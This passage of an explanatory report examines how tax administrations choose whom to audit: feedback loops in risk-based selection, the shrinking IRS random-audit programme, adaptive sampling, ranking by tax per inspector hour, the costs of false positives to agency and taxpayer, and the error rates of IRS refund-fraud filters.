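The results of one year's audits help decide where inspectors go the next, so an early mistake can perpetuate itself. Suppose 10% of cafés and 10% of taxi firms are non-compliant, and an administration happens to audit 80 cafés and 20 taxi firms in the first year. It finds about eight offending cafés and two offending taxi firms. If it allocates each year's audits in proportion to the offenders found the year before, cafés will get about 80 audits every year and will keep appearing to be four times the problem, despite the equal rates.

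*Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) proved that the loop can be worse than this. In its model, an urn holds balls of two colours, one for each district of a town. Each day a ball drawn at random decides which district an officer visits, and if the officer finds a crime, another ball of that colour goes into the urn. When the crime rates are 10% and 11%, the system eventually sends the officer only to the district with the higher rate. When the rates are equal, the long-run split of visits depends on chance and on the balls in the urn at the start, so it may be uneven even though the districts are alike. Including crimes that residents report weakens the loop but does not remove it. Tip-offs and employers' records might do the same in tax.

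This theorem describes a very simple system and is not evidence that any tax administration behaves this way. A sensible analyst would divide the number of offenders found by the number of audits, which gives 10% for both trades and breaks the loop in the café example. But a rate based on few audits can also mislead. If 10% of taxi firms are non-compliant, there is still roughly a one in eight chance that the first 20 audits find none. An administration that always audits the trade with the highest rate would then stop auditing taxi firms and never learn that the early result was due to chance.

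GAO has described a possible feedback loop in how the IRS plans audits. The division that audits refundable credits plans its work on the assumption that future audits will turn out like past ones, and it counts default audits as changes. About 60% of its default audits in fiscal year 2023 involved taxpayers who didn't respond. The plan could therefore shift towards types of return whose filers tend not to answer IRS letters, which would improve the no-change rate.

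Insurers face the same choice between investigating the claims that look fraudulent based on past experience and putting some effort into checking whether that experience is right. *Consistency of Selection Strategies for Fraud Detection* (2025) recommends investigating the highest-scoring claims most often but not always, and giving even the lowest-scoring claims a small chance of selection.

### What random audits cost

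Choosing taxpayers at random, as the IRS does for the National Research Program behind DIF, avoids the problem of selective labels. The IRS uses a *stratified* sample. It sorts returns into groups by features such as income and credits claimed, draws at random within each group, and weights the results to represent the whole country. Inspectors then go through each return nearly line by line, whereas an ordinary audit covers only a few issues. Inspectors can still miss some evasion, even in these audits.

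It also means spending many hours on people who have done little or nothing wrong, and the IRS has cut the programme back. It covered about 45,000 returns for tax year 2001 and between 12,500 and 14,200 a year from 2006 to 2015. The number fell to 3,400 in 2016 and has mostly been about 4,000 since, a reduction the IRS attributes to declining resources.

Even the 4,000 figure overstates how many random audits are left. Since tax year 2019 the IRS has used machine learning to help draw the sample, and for 2021 it drew two samples. The first had 1,500 returns. Every return in the country had a chance of selection, and the models helped group the returns so that the sample was more likely to include unfamiliar kinds of non-compliance. The second had 2,500 returns that the models expected to produce a large change in tax. Those audits may well be productive, but the returns don't represent the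 population. All else equal, going from 14,200 random audits to 1,500 triples the margin of error, although better grouping may offset some of that increase.

The loss is greatest for small groups. The programme used to include more than 2,500 returns claiming the EITC and now includes fewer than 500 a year. IRS officials told GAO that small samples also make it harder to estimate undetected evasion, because fewer inspectors will audit at least 15 comparable returns. The agency is looking at ways to fill the gaps with results from ordinary audits. That may help if it can model how it chose which returns to audit, but it brings back the selective labels that the random programme is meant to avoid.

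Nina Olson, a former National Taxpayer Advocate, asked the researcher Peter Henderson why a tax administration should keep auditing people at random now that machine learning is better at finding underreported tax. He answered that without random sampling a model can get stuck in "suboptimal feedback loops", according to Thomson Reuters' *Machine learning may improve audit efficiency, study finds*.

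### One set of audits for two purposes

Henderson's own research asks whether the IRS needs two separate sets of audits at all. Henderson, Chugg and colleagues (2022), in *Integrating Reward Maximization and Population Estimation*, worked with the IRS on a way to choose audits that bring in money and also measure compliance in the whole population. They call it Adaptive Bin Sampling, and it has five steps:

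1. A model predicts how much extra tax an audit of each return would find.
2. The administration may audit a few returns with the highest predictions outright.
3. It sorts the rest into bins of similar risk.
4. For each remaining audit it draws a bin, with riskier bins more likely to come up, and then draws a return at random from that bin.
5. It weights each result by one divided by the return's chance of selection.

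The last step, weighting each audit by the number of returns it represents, corrects for the higher audit rate among high-risk returns. In an invented example, 100 returns are high-risk and 900 are low-risk. Inspectors audit 10 high-risk returns and find an average of $5,000 in unpaid tax, then audit 9 low-risk returns and find an average of $200. The plain average of the 19 audits is about $2,700, far too high for the population. Each high-risk audit represents 10 returns and each low-risk audit represents 100, so the weighted average is (100 × $5,000 + 900 × $200) ÷ 1,000 = $680.

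The weights also create the method's main weakness. If just one of the nine low-risk audits turns up an extra $20,000, that result counts 100 times and adds $2,000 to the estimated average. The estimate is right on average over many draws, but it can be far off in any single draw. A setting controls how strongly the draw favours risky bins, and favouring them more brings in more money but makes the estimate vary more.

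The researchers tested the method on random audits from the National Research Program for 2006 to 2014. Each year, every method selected 600 returns from a pool of more than 10,000, using 500 figures from each return. Audit results arrived a year late, so the selections for 2008 could use only the results from 2006, and every method had to select at random in the first two years. The researchers repeated the test on 20 random subsets of the data.

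| How the method picked 600 returns a year | Extra tax found | Bias of the population estimate | Spread of the estimate | No-change rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All at random | $12.7m | 1.5% | 14.7% | 53.1% |
| Highest predictions only | $43.6m | 16.4% | 8.8% | 36.5% |
| Highest predictions, plus a tenth at random | $41.3m | 6.1% | 7.5% | 38.3% |
| Adaptive bins, set for revenue | $41.5m | 0.4% | 31.0% | 37.6% |
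| Adaptive bins, set for a steadier estimate | $40.5m | 0.6% | 24.5% | 38.3% |

Bias is how far the estimate is off on average, and spread is how much it varies from one subset to another. "No change" here means an adjustment of less than $200. The programme samples some groups more heavily than others, so the 53.1% in the top row isn't the national share.

Over nine years, random selection found about $2,400 per audit, while selection by highest prediction found about $8,100 (first two rows). The differences in revenue among the four methods that use predictions could be due to chance. Keeping some randomness therefore caused little or no detectable loss of revenue in the experiment, while dropping it left an estimate of non-compliance that was off by 16%.

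Henderson and colleagues prefer the adaptive bins because their estimates are mathematically guaranteed to be unbiased, which the IRS treats as a priority. But if the bias and spread in the table are combined in the standard way, as the square root of the sum of their squares, the typical error is about 25% for the steadier bins, 19% for highest predictions only, and 10% for the mixture with a tenth at random. In any single year the mixture would usually have come closest. The argument for the bins is that averaging several years shrinks random errors but leaves bias in place, and a bias of 6% in these data could be 20% in the next. An administration could also keep the mixture and estimate compliance only from the tenth drawn at random, but with so few audits the spread rises to 37.4%.

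The researchers also tried a method that favours returns where the model's predictions are uncertain, on the theory that auditing them would improve the model most. This method selected more high earners for audit without finding more money, because the model's errors were largest at high incomes.

These results come from a simulation on old audits, and the real pool is well over 10,000 times larger. The researchers warn that always picking the highest predictions may explore too little in a bigger population. They also treated the inspectors' adjustments as the truth and left out the correction for undetected evasion, so even a method that is unbiased in their sense measures only the evasion that inspectors can find.

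### Verdicts that arrive late

The simulation's one-year delay is too short for some taxpayers. According to TIGTA, corporate audits that the IRS's large-business division closed in fiscal year 2023 took more than a year on average. The division retrains its Line Anomaly Recommender on the latest returns, so the results of these audits can't quickly correct it. Audits of large partnerships can take several years.

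The classification model for individuals runs for the last time before most audit results are available. For tax year 2021, the first audits could open in October 2022, and the model's last run was in February 2023. The only results available by then came from audits that inspectors had opened and closed within about five months.

Those early results are themselves a biased sample. IRS managers told TIGTA that audits ending in no change tend to close faster, because the inspector has no adjustment to calculate or dispute. No-change rates for recent years may therefore fall as the longer cases finish. An administration that judged a new model on its first few months of closed audits could easily overestimate how many false positives it produces.

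Random audits are slower still. The IRS published its estimates of unpaid tax for tax years 2014 to 2016 in October 2022. Its $696 billion projection for 2022 still draws on those audits, adjusted for newer filing patterns. Johnson's *Delayed IRS Tax Gap Estimates Could Obscure Policy And Staffing Impacts* reported in 2026 that an update due in the fall of 2025 had not appeared.

A new tax break can begin and expire in that time. In 2025 Congress created a deduction for overtime pay and, for the first year, excused employers from reporting the amounts separately. By mid-April 2026, 25 million filers had claimed it. Holtzblatt (2026) told Congress in *The State of Federal Tax Administration in 2026* that the number raised concerns about errors, since her organisation had estimated that only 9% of potential filers would benefit. She expects no reliable data on compliance before the deduction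 expires at the end of 2028. Until then, a model that scores these claims can't learn from random audits which ones are false.

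## Setting the cut-off when inspectors are few

A tax administration can set the cut-off on a risk score at any level, but it can audit only as many people as its inspectors have time for. If the score flags more people than that, the effective cut-off depends on the inspectors' available hours. The administration then needs to know how accurate the flags are at the top of the list, and which cases are worth the hours they take.

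### From flags to audits

The share of flags that are right depends on the base rate *b*, the false positive rate *f* and the detection rate *d*, which is the share of non-compliant taxpayers the tool flags:

precision = (b × d) ÷ (b × d + (1 − b) × f)

The numerator counts the correct flags, as a share of all taxpayers. The denominator adds the compliant taxpayers whom the tool flags by mistake.

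Suppose an administration receives 1,000,000 returns, of which 5% are non-compliant, and its tool flags 60% of the non-compliant returns and 5% of the compliant ones. The tool then flags 30,000 of the 50,000 non-compliant returns and 47,500 of the 950,000 compliant ones, so 38.7% of its 77,500 flags are correct.

There are 19 compliant returns for each non-compliant one, and the tool is 12 times as likely to flag a non-compliant return as a compliant one (60% against 5%), so it raises 12 correct flags for every 19 false ones. Halving the false positive rate would change that ratio to 24 to 19 and raise precision, the share of flags that are correct, to 56%. Flagging every non-compliant return, with the false positive rate unchanged, would change the ratio only to 20 to 19, for a precision of 51%.

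Overall accuracy is close to useless here. The tool classifies 932,500 of the million returns correctly, or about 93%, but a tool that never flagged anybody would be correct for 95%.

If the administration has 150,000 inspector hours and each audit takes 30, it can do 5,000 audits, enough for about one flag in 15. Checking every flag would take 2,325,000 hours. Raising the detection rate from 60% to 70% would produce another 5,000 correct flags but no additional audits. Even with a perfect tool, at least 45,000 non-compliant taxpayers would go unaudited.

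The results of the inspections depend on the order of the flags. Two tools could both produce these 77,500 flags, with the same 30,000 correct, but sort them differently. If one puts its surest cases first, 80% of its top 5,000 might be non-compliant, compared with 45% for a tool that barely sorts them. Inspectors who work through the top 5,000 would find 4,000 offenders and investigate 1,000 honest people with the first tool, but find 2,250 offenders and investigate 2,750 honest people with the second. Both tools have the same detection rate, false positive rate and precision across all the flags, so an administration that compared only those figures would see no reason to prefer either.

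Capacity also affects the statistics that administrations report. With the better list, an honest taxpayer's risk of an audit is 1,000 in 950,000, or about 0.1%, although the tool's false positive rate is 5%. If the administration loses a third of its inspectors, it stops higher up the list, where flags are usually more accurate. Its no-change rate will probably fall, even though the tool hasn't improved and more evaders escape.

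### Ranking by tax per hour

Audits differ in how much extra tax they find and how long they take, so auditing the returns most likely to be non-compliant isn't necessarily the best use of inspectors' time. Let *y* be the extra tax an administration expects from auditing a return, *h* the hours the audit will take and *H* the hours available. The administration wants to choose the audits that maximize total *y* while keeping total *h* no greater than *H*.

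Mathematicians call this a knapsack problem, after a hiker deciding what to pack. When each audit is small compared with the budget, there is a simple rule that comes very close to the best answer: rank returns by *y ÷ h*, start at the top and stop when the hours run out. Here are three invented returns:

| | Chance of non-compliance | Extra tax if non-compliant | Expected extra tax | Hours | Expected tax per hour |
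|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Café | 90% | $1,500 | $1,350 | 5 | $270 |
| Landlord | 50% | $12,000 | $6,000 | 20 | $300 |
| Company | 30% | $100,000 | $30,000 | 150 | $200 |

The café comes first if the administration ranks by the chance of non-compliance, the company if it ranks by expected tax, and the landlord if it ranks by tax per hour. Spending 150 hours on landlords like this one would bring in $45,000, compared with $30,000 for the same time spent on the company.

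The rule works less well in a small office. If inspectors have 100 hours left, they can't begin a 150-hour audit however high it ranks, and may do better with several small cases. The rule also relies on estimates, so an administration that guesses 20 hours for an audit that takes 60 overstates the return per hour threefold.

The *shadow price* of an hour, λ, is the extra tax one more hour of auditing would bring in. It equals the yield per hour of the last audit that fits into the budget. The rule is then to audit a return if *y* is greater than *λ × h*, which means the audit brings in more than the same hours could bring in elsewhere.

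Suppose the administration with 150,000 hours has 2,000 cases that would bring in $500 an hour, 4,000 that would bring in $250 and others that would bring in $100. Its inspectors finish all of the $500 cases and 3,000 of the $250 cases, for a total of $52.5 million. The shadow price is $250 an hour. If the administration loses a third of its hours and drops only $250 cases, it loses $12.5 million, or 24% of the revenue. If it instead cuts the $500 and $250 audits by the same proportion, it loses a third of the revenue.

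The IRS collected $6.5 billion from audits in fiscal year 2025, down 35% from $10 billion the year before, according to CBS News' *IRS audit revenue plunged following mass layoffs, Treasury watchdog finds*. Its examination and collection workforce shrank by 36% between fiscal year 2024 and January 2026. The comparison is rough, since the staffing figure runs past the end of the fiscal year, part of the money came from audits opened earlier, and a few large cases can move the total. Still, nothing in these figures suggests that the IRS lost only its least productive hours, which would have reduced revenue by a smaller percentage than staffing.

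In practice, a tax administration has several shadow prices for staff time, because its employees' hours aren't interchangeable. An employee who handles letters about tax credits can't take over the audit of a large partnership next week. If an extra hour would bring in $100 in one office and $900 in another, the administration has a staffing problem that risk scores can't solve.

### When fewer false positives mean less money

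Suppose an office has 2,000 hours for audits. It could do 100 short audits, 80% of which find unpaid tax, averaging $4,000. That would raise $320,000, or $160 an hour. Or it could do 80 longer audits, half of which find unpaid tax, averaging $12,000. That would raise $480,000, or $240 an hour. With the longer audits, the office would raise 50% more money but audit 40 compliant taxpayers instead of 20.

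Ranking by tax per hour treats those 40 people as costing nothing beyond the inspector's time. To count them, let *p* be the chance that a taxpayer is non-compliant and *k* the amount of revenue the administration would give up to spare one compliant taxpayer an audit. The ranking becomes:

(y − k × (1 − p)) ÷ h

If *k* is $2,000, the short audits are worth $140 an hour and the long ones $200, so the office should still choose the long ones. At $8,000 both are worth $80, and above that the office should choose the short ones. The $8,000 is the extra $160,000 from the long audits divided by the 20 extra honest people they affect. That is far too much to give up to spare someone a letter asking for two receipts, but it may not be too much to spare a small firm a field audit that occupies it for months.

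Statistics alone cannot determine *k*, because it is partly a judgment about how the state should treat people who have done nothing wrong. An administration that declines to choose a value still makes that judgment through how it ranks cases. Ranking only by revenue sets *k* at zero, while ranking only by the chance of non-compliance ignores how much money is at stake.

The IRS faced this conflict when it piloted a new model for selecting Form 1040 returns to audit. The model brought in more tax per hour than the current method but had a higher no-change rate. The agency began developing the model around January 2020 and tested it with random sampling and controls, but managers had still not decided whether to use it when TIGTA reported in May 2025.

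Their hesitation is understandable, because the IRS treats the no-change rate as a key measure of how well it selects returns. In February 2024 its commissioner told Congress that AI tools already in use could reduce no-change audits. The new model had a worse no-change rate but did better on tax per hour. IRS policy doesn't settle which measure should take priority, because staff are meant to weigh the probability of substantial error, the efficient use of inspectors and fair coverage of every class of taxpayer, with the aim of promoting voluntary compliance.

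TIGTA published the direction of both results but not their size, so outsiders can't repeat the calculation that gave $8,000 above. The strength of the case for the model depends on how much extra money it raised for each additional fruitless audit.

A former Treasury Secretary directed the IRS not to raise audit rates above historical levels for households with incomes below $400,000, and the agency's researchers acknowledged that this would affect whom the model could select. Under such a limit, inspectors may have to skip high-scoring returns from a group that has reached its quota, so they can't simply work down one list.

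There is no public sign that the IRS has deployed the model since. In January 2026, TIGTA's recommendation to use audit results to refine the model, "if deployed", was still open. Two months later, GAO reported that an official in the IRS research unit thought one AI model for prioritising returns might never be used, because the programme might not have enough staff to do the audits. GAO doesn't name the model, so it may be a different one.

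A good ranking is more useful when inspectors are scarce, but an audit programme needs a minimum number of inspectors before any ranking is useful, and a new model needs staff to maintain it. Between January and May 2025, the research unit lost 63 employees who worked on AI, about a tenth of its staff.

### If only fruitless checks cost anything

Sabato, Sarwate and Srebro (2018), in *Auditing*, study a theoretical model in which a learner is penalized for a check only when the person turns out to be honest. The learner aims to find the line between fraud and honesty while checking as few honest people as possible. Their motive is fraud detection generally, with credit cards as the main example.

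Suppose 1,000 returns are ranked by score, and every return above some unknown cut-off is non-compliant. The fastest way to find the cut-off is to check the middle return, discard the half that can't contain the cut-off, and repeat. This takes about ten checks, and in the worst case all ten fall on honest people. Sabato and her co-authors instead start at the top and work down. Each check finds unpaid tax until the first honest return, which marks the cut-off, so the method checks only one honest person however long the list is.

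This supports the ordinary practice of auditing from the top of the list, but only under the model's assumption about costs. If the cut-off lies just below the 300th return, working down the list takes 301 audits. At 30 hours each, they take 9,030 hours, compared with 300 hours for the halving method. The extra hours are worthwhile for an administration that wants the tax from those 300 returns and has the hours available, but one that can do only 100 audits will never reach the cut-off.

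Real scores also put some honest people above some cheats. If there are at most *k* such exceptions (*k* is a count here, not the price above), the inspector continues until *k* + 1 audits have been fruitless, then picks the cut-off that best fits the results. With 50 exceptions among the 1,000 returns, the inspector stops after 51 fruitless audits. This method requires knowing a limit on the exceptions in advance. Sabato and colleagues prove that without one, the advantage over ordinary methods largely disappears in this setting.

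They also consider returns with several figures, each with a normal range. If honest returns lie inside all the ranges and dishonest ones fall outside at least one, two fruitless checks per figure are enough to find every dishonest return. Ten figures need at most 20 fruitless checks, whereas a method designed to minimise the total number of checks might have to examine every return. The guarantee no longer holds if the dishonest returns lie inside the ranges and the honest ones outside. For some sets of returns, the fruitless checks can then equal the number of returns. Evaders who copy an ordinary return create a situation close to this.

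### Counting what taxpayers pay afterwards

An audit can also change what a taxpayer reports in later years. Someone caught by inspectors may become more careful or drop out of the tax system. Lacoste and Farooq (2025), in *Optimal Audit Targeting with Machine Learning*, include these later effects in an audit ranking for Pakistan, where Farooq works for the federal tax administration.

Their score can be written as:

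score = (v × (R₁ + R₂) − g × W) ÷ C

R₁ is the money the audit recovers at once, R₂ is the change in what the taxpayer pays in later years, and C is what the audit costs the administration. W is the amount the taxpayer would pay to avoid the audit. The weights *v*, the worth of a dollar of public revenue, and *g*, the worth of a dollar in this taxpayer's pocket, are value judgments. An earlier version, *Optimizing Policy Targeting with Machine Learning* (Lacoste and Farooq, 2024), derives W as the sum of R₁, R₂ and the taxpayer's own burden of paperwork and professional fees.

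For example, suppose an audit costs $500, recovers $1,000 now and $2,000 later, and burdens the taxpayer with $200 of paperwork, so W is $3,200. If a public dollar is worth 1.5 and the taxpayer is well enough off that *g* is 1, the score is (4,500 − 3,200) ÷ 500, or 2.6. If the taxpayer is poorer and *g* is 1.4, the score drops to 0.04. Both audits recover the same amount, but only the audit of the better-off taxpayer seems worth doing.

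Pakistan suits this research because, unusually, it chose all its income tax audits in 2014 and 2015 at random. If similar people in the audited and unaudited groups later pay different amounts of tax, the audit is therefore the likely cause. The 2024 version of the study uses the returns of about 2.8 million people, of whom about 31,000 a year faced an audit.

Over three years of random audits, inspectors found evasion in 80% of the firms they audited. With the same number of audits, even a perfect detector of evaders would therefore find only a quarter more of them than random selection. When evasion is this common, its likelihood is a poor guide to which firms to audit. It is more useful to compare how much each audit brings in and what it costs.

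Lacoste and Farooq trained several types of machine learning model on the random years to predict R₁ and R₂ for each person. They estimated C from the spending of regional tax offices and surveys of how officers use their time. Then they applied the ranking to 2016, the first year Pakistan did not choose all audits at random. The actual audits that year raised $0.21 for each dollar spent, and the researchers calculate that their ranking would have raised $3.59.

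The real programme lost about $1,700 per audit after costs, while the alternative selection would have gained about $2,800. If both sets of figures describe the same audits, the real audits cost about $2,150 each and brought in about $450, while the alternative ones would have cost half as much and brought in almost $3,900. Most of the improvement would come from extra revenue, and the rest from avoiding expensive cases.

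Going after the largest immediate recoveries turned out to be a mistake. The researchers found evidence that when an audit uncovers a lot of evasion, it can push people into the informal economy, where they pay nothing. For example, a shopkeeper might pay $600 a year and owe $2,000 in hidden tax. The administration would record an audit that recovers the $2,000 as a success, but if the shopkeeper then stops filing for five years, the state ends up $1,000 worse off, before the cost of the audit.

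The $3.59 is a prediction, since nobody has run these audits. Lacoste and Farooq compared their forecasts of immediate recovery with real audit results, including results from three later years, and found that the forecasts stayed accurate. The large gain also depends partly on forecasts of later revenue, which are harder to check because nobody can observe what the same person would have paid both with and without an audit.

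A study of Pakistan's VAT gives more reason for caution. *A Bird in the Hand*, by Best, Shah and Waseem, used random audits of firms and found no change in more than ten aspects of their behaviour, either soon after the audit or later. Both studies can be right, since income tax and VAT may work differently, and an average of zero can result from some firms paying more and others paying less. But if R₂ is close to zero for every taxpayer, the ranking again depends only on immediate revenue and cost.

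The two studies agree on cost. Best reports that the very largest firms yield the most money but are also the most expensive to audit, so the net benefit peaks around the 90th percentile of firm size. The VAT audits found unpaid tax in about a third of firms, far less than the 80% reported above, and the state recovered only 22% of the unpaid tax they detected. An administration that ranks firms by tax assessed could easily choose different firms from one that ranks them by tax collected.

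### The theory of the best audit rate

All these rankings treat the returns as fixed. If taxpayers know roughly how the administration chooses whom to audit, they will file different returns, and a good theory has to allow for that. *Optimal Tax Audits Using Predictions* (Caspi, Goldin and colleagues, 2024) sets out such a theory for an administration that sees each person's return and some outside information, such as bank reports, and assigns each combination of the two an audit rate between 0% and 100%.

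They then consider what happens if the administration raises the audit rate slightly for one group, say landlords who report little rent but have large bank deposits. The additional landlords audited pay more tax and penalties and spend time on the audit. The state gains that money but has to pay its inspectors. Other landlords in the group notice the greater risk and report more rent. At the best audit rate, these effects of a small increase add up to zero, unless audits of the group are so valuable that the rate should be 100% or so wasteful that it should be 0%.

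A simple ranking does not account for how the other landlords react. An audit that finds little can still be worthwhile if the risk of being audited keeps many other people honest. *Optimal Tax Administration* (Keen and Slemrod, 2016) proposed a measure of such effects, the *enforcement elasticity of tax revenue*, which is roughly the percentage by which revenue rises when enforcement rises by 1%. Caspi and his co-authors use a similar measure for each group.

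In this theory, a transfer from a taxpayer to the state isn't a gain in itself, because the taxpayer loses what the state collects. An inspector hour with a shadow price of $250 that costs the administration $80 is profitable for the treasury, but whether it benefits society depends on who pays the $250 and how the state uses it.

Ranking returns by expected tax ignores how uncertain each prediction is. Suppose two groups of ten people file identical-looking returns. Audits would find that everyone in the first group owes $1,000, while in the second, one person owes $10,000 and nine owe nothing. The ranking treats the groups alike because the average is $1,000 in both. Caspi and colleagues argue that the second group may be the better target, because someone who hid that much is probably richer than the return suggests, and a richer person misses the money less.

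That argument conflicts with the aim of reducing false positives, since the uneven group contains nine false positives and the even group contains none. The paper acknowledges that society might weigh the costs of an audit by whether the person complied, as the term *k* does. If the costs to compliant people are given enough weight, the even group becomes the better choice.

The theory can also be used to value new data. A bank report helps an administration choose which landlords to audit if it separates those worth auditing from the rest, but not if it raises every landlord's expected tax by the same amount. The value of such data rises in proportion to the variance they explain in the benefits of individual audits. Because variance is a squared measure, data that separate people twice as widely are worth four times as much.

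Caspi and colleagues don't apply their formulas to real audits, and they make two strong assumptions. They assume that taxpayers judge their own audit risk correctly, which is hard to do when the IRS keeps the DIF formula secret. They also assume that people's incomes are fixed, so an audit changes only what they report. The model therefore leaves out shopkeepers who respond by closing the business or moving it into the informal economy. Caspi and colleagues consider such responses easy to add in theory, but someone would first have to measure how many people react that way.

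## What it costs to check a flagged case

Ranking cases by tax per hour requires an estimate of the hours, and audits take hours because a risk score can't settle a case. Suppose a model gives the separated father's credit claim a 90% chance of being wrong. Of every 100 fathers with that score, ten are entitled to the credit, and an auditor can't tell which ten from the score alone. The legal question is whether this boy lived with his father for more than half the year. To answer it, the auditor needs evidence about where the boy lived, which a school record or a doctor's letter can help provide.

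The answer also has to hold up on appeal or in court. If the father disputes a denial, the tax agency could not defend it by arguing that people like him are usually wrong.

### From a flag to an assessment

In the United States, taxpayers generally have to prove their own deductions and credits, so they do much of the work in a letter audit. Hidden income is harder to check. A café owner who pockets cash has no receipt for it, so the inspector has to reconstruct the takings from bank deposits, supplier invoices and menu prices.

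An inspector normally starts by reading the return alongside earlier returns and reports from banks and employers. This is the cheapest step, and it sometimes clears the taxpayer, for instance when an odd deposit came from selling a car. Otherwise, the inspector requests records and waits for them. The wait uses few staff hours, but it keeps the case open and any refund frozen. If the records leave gaps, the inspector may interview the taxpayer or visit the business to see whether its stock and staff match the books.

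Connected businesses add to the work. If the café rents its premises from a company owned by the owner's brother, the inspector may need that company's books to judge whether the rent is genuine. The extreme case is large partnerships, some of which have several tiers of other partnerships and thousands of partners. TIGTA gives the difficulty of tracing transactions through the tiers as one reason for their high no-change rate, so a no-change result may mean only that the inspector couldn't trace the transactions.

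Once the inspector has a figure, a supervisor may review it, and lawyers may have to advise on a disputed point. If the taxpayer disagrees, the IRS issues a notice of deficiency, which formally states the extra tax. The taxpayer then has 90 days to petition the Tax Court. Appeals of cases not before a court took an average of 337 days in fiscal year 2025, according to the *Objectives Report to Congress Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) from the Taxpayer Advocate Service, an independent office inside the IRS.

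A compliant taxpayer's case usually ends before these later stages, so a false positive probably costs the administration less than the average audit of the same type, unless the inspector keeps looking for a problem that doesn't exist.

### What an audit costs the IRS

The best cost figures come from *A Welfare Analysis of Tax Audits Across the Income Distribution* (Boning, Hendren and colleagues, 2025), which combines the IRS's internal accounts with its logs of individual audits. Face-to-face audits cost $6,418 on average, about eleven times the $564 average for letter audits.

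Only 19% of the face-to-face figure, or about $1,200, was pay for the hours enforcement officers spent on enforcement. At an assumed wage of $50 an hour, that covers about 24 hours. The rest went to managers, support staff, benefits, rent, central overheads and the time officers spent on other work.

Whether to use $1,200 or $6,418 as the cost of a face-to-face audit depends on the decision. An office that avoids one fruitless audit frees the officer's hours, but its rent stays the same. An agency that wants to double its audits will eventually need more managers and desks. *Algorithmic Fairness and Vertical Equity* counts only the auditor's recorded time, valued at the auditor's wage, and leaves out overheads, time spent on appeals and lawyers' fees. By that measure, an audit that recovers $3,000 brings in about $2.50 for each dollar spent, but it recovers less than half of the full $6,418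 cost.

False positives raise the cost of each correct flag. At the 40% precision in the first section's example, inspectors do two and a half audits on average to find one non-compliant taxpayer. If every audit costs the average amount, each correct flag costs $1,410 by letter and $16,045 face to face. Raising precision to 80% would halve both figures.

Audits pay for themselves on average. Boning and colleagues estimate that the audits they studied, of returns for tax years 2010 to 2014, directly raised a little more than $2 for each dollar spent. They also used a 40% fall in audits over those years to estimate the return on additional audits. An extra dollar spent auditing taxpayers in the top tenth by income would yield more than $12, compared with $5 for those in the bottom half.

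These larger ratios include the extra tax that people pay in the years after an audit, which the researchers estimated at three or more times the initial revenue. They based that estimate on the IRS's detailed, face-to-face random audits. A letter asking for a school record may affect later behaviour much less, so the ratios are a poor guide to the value of letter audits.

### What it costs the taxpayer

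None of these figures includes the taxpayer's costs. The father may lose a day's pay collecting papers from a school and a landlord. In an invented example, a self-employed plumber might spend 20 hours, worth $40 each, on a face-to-face audit and pay an accountant $150 an hour for eight hours. The total of $2,000 would add almost a third to the $6,418 the IRS spends. It leaves out the worry, which may well be worst for people who did nothing wrong and don't understand why the IRS chose them.

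An adviser's bill also depends on how easily the adviser can deal with the IRS. The Taxpayer Advocate Service reports that the agency's online account for tax professionals lacks functions they need, so they fall back on fax, post and phone calls.

Many taxpayers never send any papers. *Tax Audits and Their Effects on Tax Compliance* (Beer, Erard and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2018 figure from the Advocate that about 40% of people audited by letter answer neither the audit letters nor the notice of deficiency that follows. It also describes a survey of people the IRS had audited, in which most of those audited by letter said they had never been audited. GAO adds that low-income taxpayers can be harder to reach because they move often or have no bank account.

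For people on low incomes, a frozen refund may be the largest cost. The refund can be a substantial part of a year's income, and families often plan to spend it on rent, car repairs or health care. A taxpayer who eventually gets the whole amount may still have borrowed at a high rate while waiting.

### Refunds stopped by fraud filters

The IRS's refund-fraud filters stop far more payments than its audits do. One group screens for identity theft, in which a criminal files a return under someone else's Social Security number to collect a refund. The other screens for other refund fraud, such as invented wages.

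The IRS ran 76 identity-theft filters in the 2025 filing season, according to TIGTA's *The IRS Continues to Improve the Detection and Prevention of Individual Identity Theft* (2026). When a filter flags a return, the IRS generally holds the refund and compares the return with other data. It cleared 955,000 returns this way in 2024 and 2025 without writing to the taxpayer. If the comparison doesn't clear the return, the IRS sends a letter, and the taxpayer has to verify the return online, by phone, in person or by mail. Once the taxpayer does, the IRS processes the return and pays the refund, unless another check finds a different problem.

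The Taxpayer Advocate Service's "false positive rate" and the IRS's "false detection rate" are both the percentage of flagged returns that are legitimate, which is 100% minus precision in this report's terms. For identity theft, "legitimate" means only that the real taxpayer filed the return, which may still contain errors.

| Filters | Period | Legitimate share of flagged returns |
|---|---|---|
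| Identity theft | 2018–2022 | 59% on average (range 47–63%) |
| Identity theft | 2023 | 55% |
| Identity theft | 2024 | 52% |
| Other refund fraud | January to 24 October 2018 | 81% |
| Other refund fraud, except "Filter X" | 2019 | 71% |

The identity-theft figures come from TIGTA. The 2018 figure for other fraud comes from the Taxpayer Advocate Service's *IRS Fraud Detection*, and the 2019 figure from Bloomberg Law's *Refund Delays Continue to Be Big Problem for IRS, Advocate Says* (2020). Filter X, a new filter, stopped nearly 1.1 million returns in the 2019 season, and the IRS eventually paid more than half of those refunds.

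The identity-theft filters stopped 2.4 million legitimate returns in 2024. These made up about half of all flagged returns but only 1.4% of the 163.5 million returns filed. The 1.4% is close to the false positive rate as this report defines it, since nearly all returns are legitimate.

Of the 4.4 million returns the filters selected in 2024, the IRS had confirmed only 185,000 (about 4%) as identity theft by late December. If 2.4 million were legitimate, roughly 1.8 million were neither cleared nor confirmed. Many of these probably came from thieves who gave up when the letter arrived, but some may have come from real taxpayers who never saw it. If a quarter of the 1.8 million were legitimate, the legitimate share of all selected returns would rise from about 55% to 65%.

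TIGTA also reports that selections rose from 78,000 in 2023 to 263,000 in 2024 when the IRS widened some filters to cover a type of return (redacted in the report) that they had previously excluded. The legitimate share rose from 22% to 50%, so the filters caught about 71,000 more suspect returns and 114,000 more legitimate ones. About 62% of the additional selections were therefore legitimate, compared with 50% of all selections in 2024. To judge whether a wider filter is worthwhile, an administration needs the rate for the additional cases.

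Part of the harm depends on how quickly staff clear the errors. For 2018, the IRS reported that 81% of the returns flagged by its non-identity-theft filters were legitimate. It also reported an "operational performance rate" of 63%, which it calculated by removing legitimate returns cleared within two weeks of selection from the numerator but not the denominator. The IRS therefore cleared 18 of every 100 flagged returns within two weeks. Of the 82 refunds still on hold, 63 (77%) were for legitimate returns.

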